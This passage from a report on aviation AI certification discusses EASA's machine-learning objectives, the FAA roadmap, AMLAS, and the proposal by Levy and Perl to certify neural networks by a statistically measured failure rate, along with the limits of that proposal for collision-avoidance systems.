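EASA has since released Proposed Issue 03 for a ten-week consultation. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present for the whole operation. It also renumbers the objectives, keeps LM-10 almost word for word, and splits LM-04 into a bound that developers predict beforehand and a check they make afterwards. Christensen and colleagues think a Safety Net satisfies the check but acknowledge that the bounds from statistical theory are still too loose for the prediction.

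EASA issued its first regulatory proposal on AI, as opposed to a concept paper, in November 2025 and took comments for three months, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a general framework in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

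### The FAA's position

The FAA accepts DO-178C and its supplements as one way to show compliance, so a US applicant can already use formal analysis under DO-333. For machine learning, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance gives principles, not detailed objectives of the kind EASA has published. The FAA favors introducing machine learning gradually, starting with less critical uses, and relying on industry standards where possible. The roadmap also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in operation. The collision-avoidance networks in the verification studies are all of the first kind, which is much easier to verify because a proof about a network remains valid as long as its weights don't change.

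Outside aviation regulation, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) also treats formal verification as one possible kind of evidence and uses ACAS Xu as an example. It adds that developers must demonstrate that the formal model is itself valid, a condition that matters for all the proofs about aircraft motion.

### The case for statistical certification

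Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify systems by measured failure rate instead of by proof. A public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A test program would then estimate the system's failure rate, with an upper bound, and the system would pass or fail based on the result.

According to one proposal, laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to control risk but do not state an acceptable level as a number. Under the proposed scheme, the authority openly makes the value judgment about what level is acceptable, and engineers only measure whether the system meets it. The test needs no access to the network's weights and works on systems too large for exact verification.

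gRoMA, which applies RoMA to a whole class of inputs, selects random examples from the class. For each example, it uses RoMA to estimate how often a small random change produces a wrong answer. It then averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. That may be useful for some products, but it is far from the limit of one failure in a billion hours that aviation sets for its most critical functions.

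Christensen and colleagues, citing EASA's concept paper, point out that no finite set of tests can certify correctness over a complete input space. This is an argument against relying on sampled tests, but it does not rule out Levy and Perl's proposal, which accepts a small probability of failure. The question is whether a low average probability of failure is enough.

For collision avoidance, an average failure rate can hide the cases that matter most. If the failure rate is zero around 99 of 100 sampled encounters and 1% around the other, the average is only 0.01%, but an aircraft that regularly flies in the bad conditions faces a risk a hundred times higher. The ACAS Xu prototype had such a weak spot where the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

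The aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, which Levy and Perl cite as proof that regulators can set numerical thresholds for complex systems, applies to functions of the aircraft. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software, and developers cannot treat a software level as one. They gain approval through requirements, reviews and verification. Certifying a network by its measured failure rate would therefore be a new practice in aviation software.

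Levy and Perl also acknowledge that RoMA's assumption of normally distributed scores does not hold for every kind of input. The method measures only random failures, not deliberate attacks.

Their case is stronger for networks that read camera images, because developers have no complete table to compare the network with and cannot check every input. EASA's objective LM-04 requires a quantified bound on generalization, but EASA concedes in its guidance that the available statistical bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have unreasonable amounts of data.
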